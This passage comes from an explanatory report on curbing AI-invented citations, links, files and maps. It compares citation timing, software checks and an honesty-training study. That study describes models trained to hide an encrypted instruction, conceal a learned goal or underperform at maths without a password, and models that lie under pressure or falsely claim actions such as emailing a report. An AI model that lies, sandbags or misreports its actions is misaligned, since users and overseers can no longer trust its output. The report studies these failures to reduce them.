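| FEVER (checking claims) | 77% / 67% | 70% / 75% | 3.0 / 2.8 |

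Citing afterwards covered more of the expected sources than citing while writing in all four tests, but it was less correct in three. Saxena and colleagues still recommend it for high-stakes uses. They describe citing while writing as the slower approach, although it was faster in three of the tests.

Those conclusions are based on more elaborate methods. On ALCE, the method that added citations after writing reached 75% coverage in 6.1 seconds, while the one that cited during writing reached 37% in 17.2 seconds. On FEVER, citing during writing was more correct than citing afterwards (94% compared with 77%) but covered fewer of the expected sources (27% compared with 74%). These methods differ in much more than when they add citations, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

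Two library specialists also assessed the answers. On average across all the methods and tests, they judged 78% of answers correct when the system cited after writing and 69% when it cited while writing. They found "citation hallucination" in 37% and 41% respectively. They also counted real sources from outside the test's own collection as hallucinations, so these figures aren't rates of invented sources.

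Saxena and colleagues conclude that retrieval consistently improved results under both approaches, but their table shows that correctness for citing afterwards on ALCE fell from 88% without retrieval to 34% with it. They don't explain the drop, and it makes the results for that test hard to trust.

Neither approach prevents invented links by itself. In the paper's example of citing afterwards without retrieval, the model writes out a Wikipedia address, which it could get wrong just as easily as while drafting. Whether software or the model supplies the address matters more than when the citation is added. Citing afterwards also makes the "post-rationalized" citations described earlier more likely.

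### Download buttons and maps

The same rule works for files. The model can request a file, but only the software can display a download button, and only after a tool has returned a stored file. If the Ghent chatbot writes a link to `sandbox:/mnt/data/crash_report.pdf`, the software looks for a file ID that matches the path and, if it finds one, replaces the path with a button.

If there is no matching ID, the software should check the folder for the file before it removes the path, because the file may still exist. If the file isn't there, the software should show a message such as "No file was created" in place of the link. If it only removed the path, the sentence "I have created the report" would stay on the screen, and the user might keep looking for a button.

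A button can still link to a faulty file, so the software can run the size and type checks described earlier before it displays the button. It can also copy the file to longer-term storage or show when it will expire.

The software can wait to open an interactive map panel until a mapping tool has returned a map that loads and contains some data. To place a marker, the model can write a gazetteer ID and let software insert the recorded coordinates. The marker would still be in the wrong town if the model chose the ID for White Bird instead of Grangeville. Some of the parts already exist. For example, Google Cloud lists Google Maps among the services that can supply retrieved references.

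A generated picture of a map has no IDs to look up. A product can instead draw the map from real map data and let the model choose only the area, colours and layers. A weather office that put its forecast on a stored base map would not have shown "Whata Bod". If the product does use an image generator, it can label the result as an illustration and not offer it for navigation.

These rules control what appears on the screen, so they can't catch every false claim in the text. For example, "I emailed the report" contains no path to remove. The interface can show a receipt for each action a tool completed, but users have to learn that an action without a receipt may not have happened.

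### Training and prompting for honesty

Developers can also try to make the model itself more honest. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this on models based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5. The paper counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it was false, even if the model did not mean to deceive anyone.

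There were five test settings. In two, the ordinary Sonnet 3.7 lied under pressure, for example when its instructions gave it the role of a campaign worker. In the other three, the researchers used models specially trained to hide something:

- One model followed an encrypted instruction but denied knowing about it.
- Another concealed a goal it had learned in training.
- A third did worse at maths unless the prompt contained a password.

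The most effective training used conversations that encouraged dishonesty but ended in an honest reply. In one, a car-repair assistant has instructions to play down safety faults, but admits this when the user asks. This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that described an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material, such as code, helped much less, so the gain probably didn't come just from disrupting the models' earlier training.

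Results varied widely by setting. The combined method reached about 80% or more in three settings, but the researchers made the least progress with the model that had a hidden goal. The starting point of 27% does not measure honesty in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which the models often lied. In one setting, they kept only questions that Sonnet 3.7 had answered falsely, so its honesty rate started at zero.

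None of the five settings tested whether the model invents sources. A model that guesses a title may have no belief about whether the paper exists, in which case the guess isn't a lie under this definition. The training may be more relevant when a model falsely claims to have taken an action, since its own context can show that no tool ran. When the researchers made the training examples, they told the model to admit uncertainty "rather than making up information". The training could therefore plausibly reduce invented references, but somebody would have to test it on requests for sources.

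Wang and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether a response contained falsehoods. The average AUC was 0.82 without extra training and 0.88 with the best combination of training and prompting. On ordinary requests, most of these detectors flagged about 5% of responses. Some of these contained errors, but the researchers didn't know how many should have been flagged. A developer who blocked every flagged response would probably lose many good ones.

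Telling a model not to invent sources is less effective than checking its citations against a list of real ones. OpenAI's citation guide tells the model never to invent source IDs, which may reduce the number of bad ones, but software can reject an ID that isn't on the list even when the model doesn't follow the instruction. Where there is nothing to look up, it can help to use prompts that require the model to report when a tool fails, and training that rewards it for abstaining.

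### What prevention costs

Strict rules produce more refusals. Yelp tells its model to answer only from the retrieved articles, so the chatbot should decline a question they don't cover, even if the model could answer it correctly. For cancellations and reviews, where mistakes carry high legal or financial risk, the chatbot gives a prewritten response instead of a generated one. These limits are reasonable for a support desk but would make a general assistant much less useful.

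Checking takes time too. In the four tests by Saxena and colleagues, the retrieval version took an average of 4.8 seconds when it cited while writing and 7.0 seconds when it cited afterwards. Few people would mind waiting two extra seconds for a research report, but the delay could be annoying in a conversation. OpenAI's longest searches take several minutes, though most of that time is spent on research rather than on checking links.

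The least visible drawback is the removal of good links. The link test by Rao and colleagues couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses. Suppose an answer service displays 1,000 links and the test can't classify 200 of them. If their browser audit is representative, about 64 of the 200 open a real page, 114 lead to a paywall or robot check, and 22 are dead. Removing all 200 would delete at least 64 working links to get rid of 22 dead ones, and many of the deleted links would lead to academic publishers.

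When software cannot check a link whose address came from a search result, it has good reason to keep the link, because a tool found the page. It can mark the link "could not be checked" and let the reader decide. An address that the model wrote itself has no such support, but it may still be right, especially if it leads to a well-known home page. The software can search for the page and insert the address it finds, or show the site's name without a link. For a payment page or a software package, where a single false address could cause someone to lose money or passwords, it makes more sense to remove every link that fails the check, even though this will also remove some good links.
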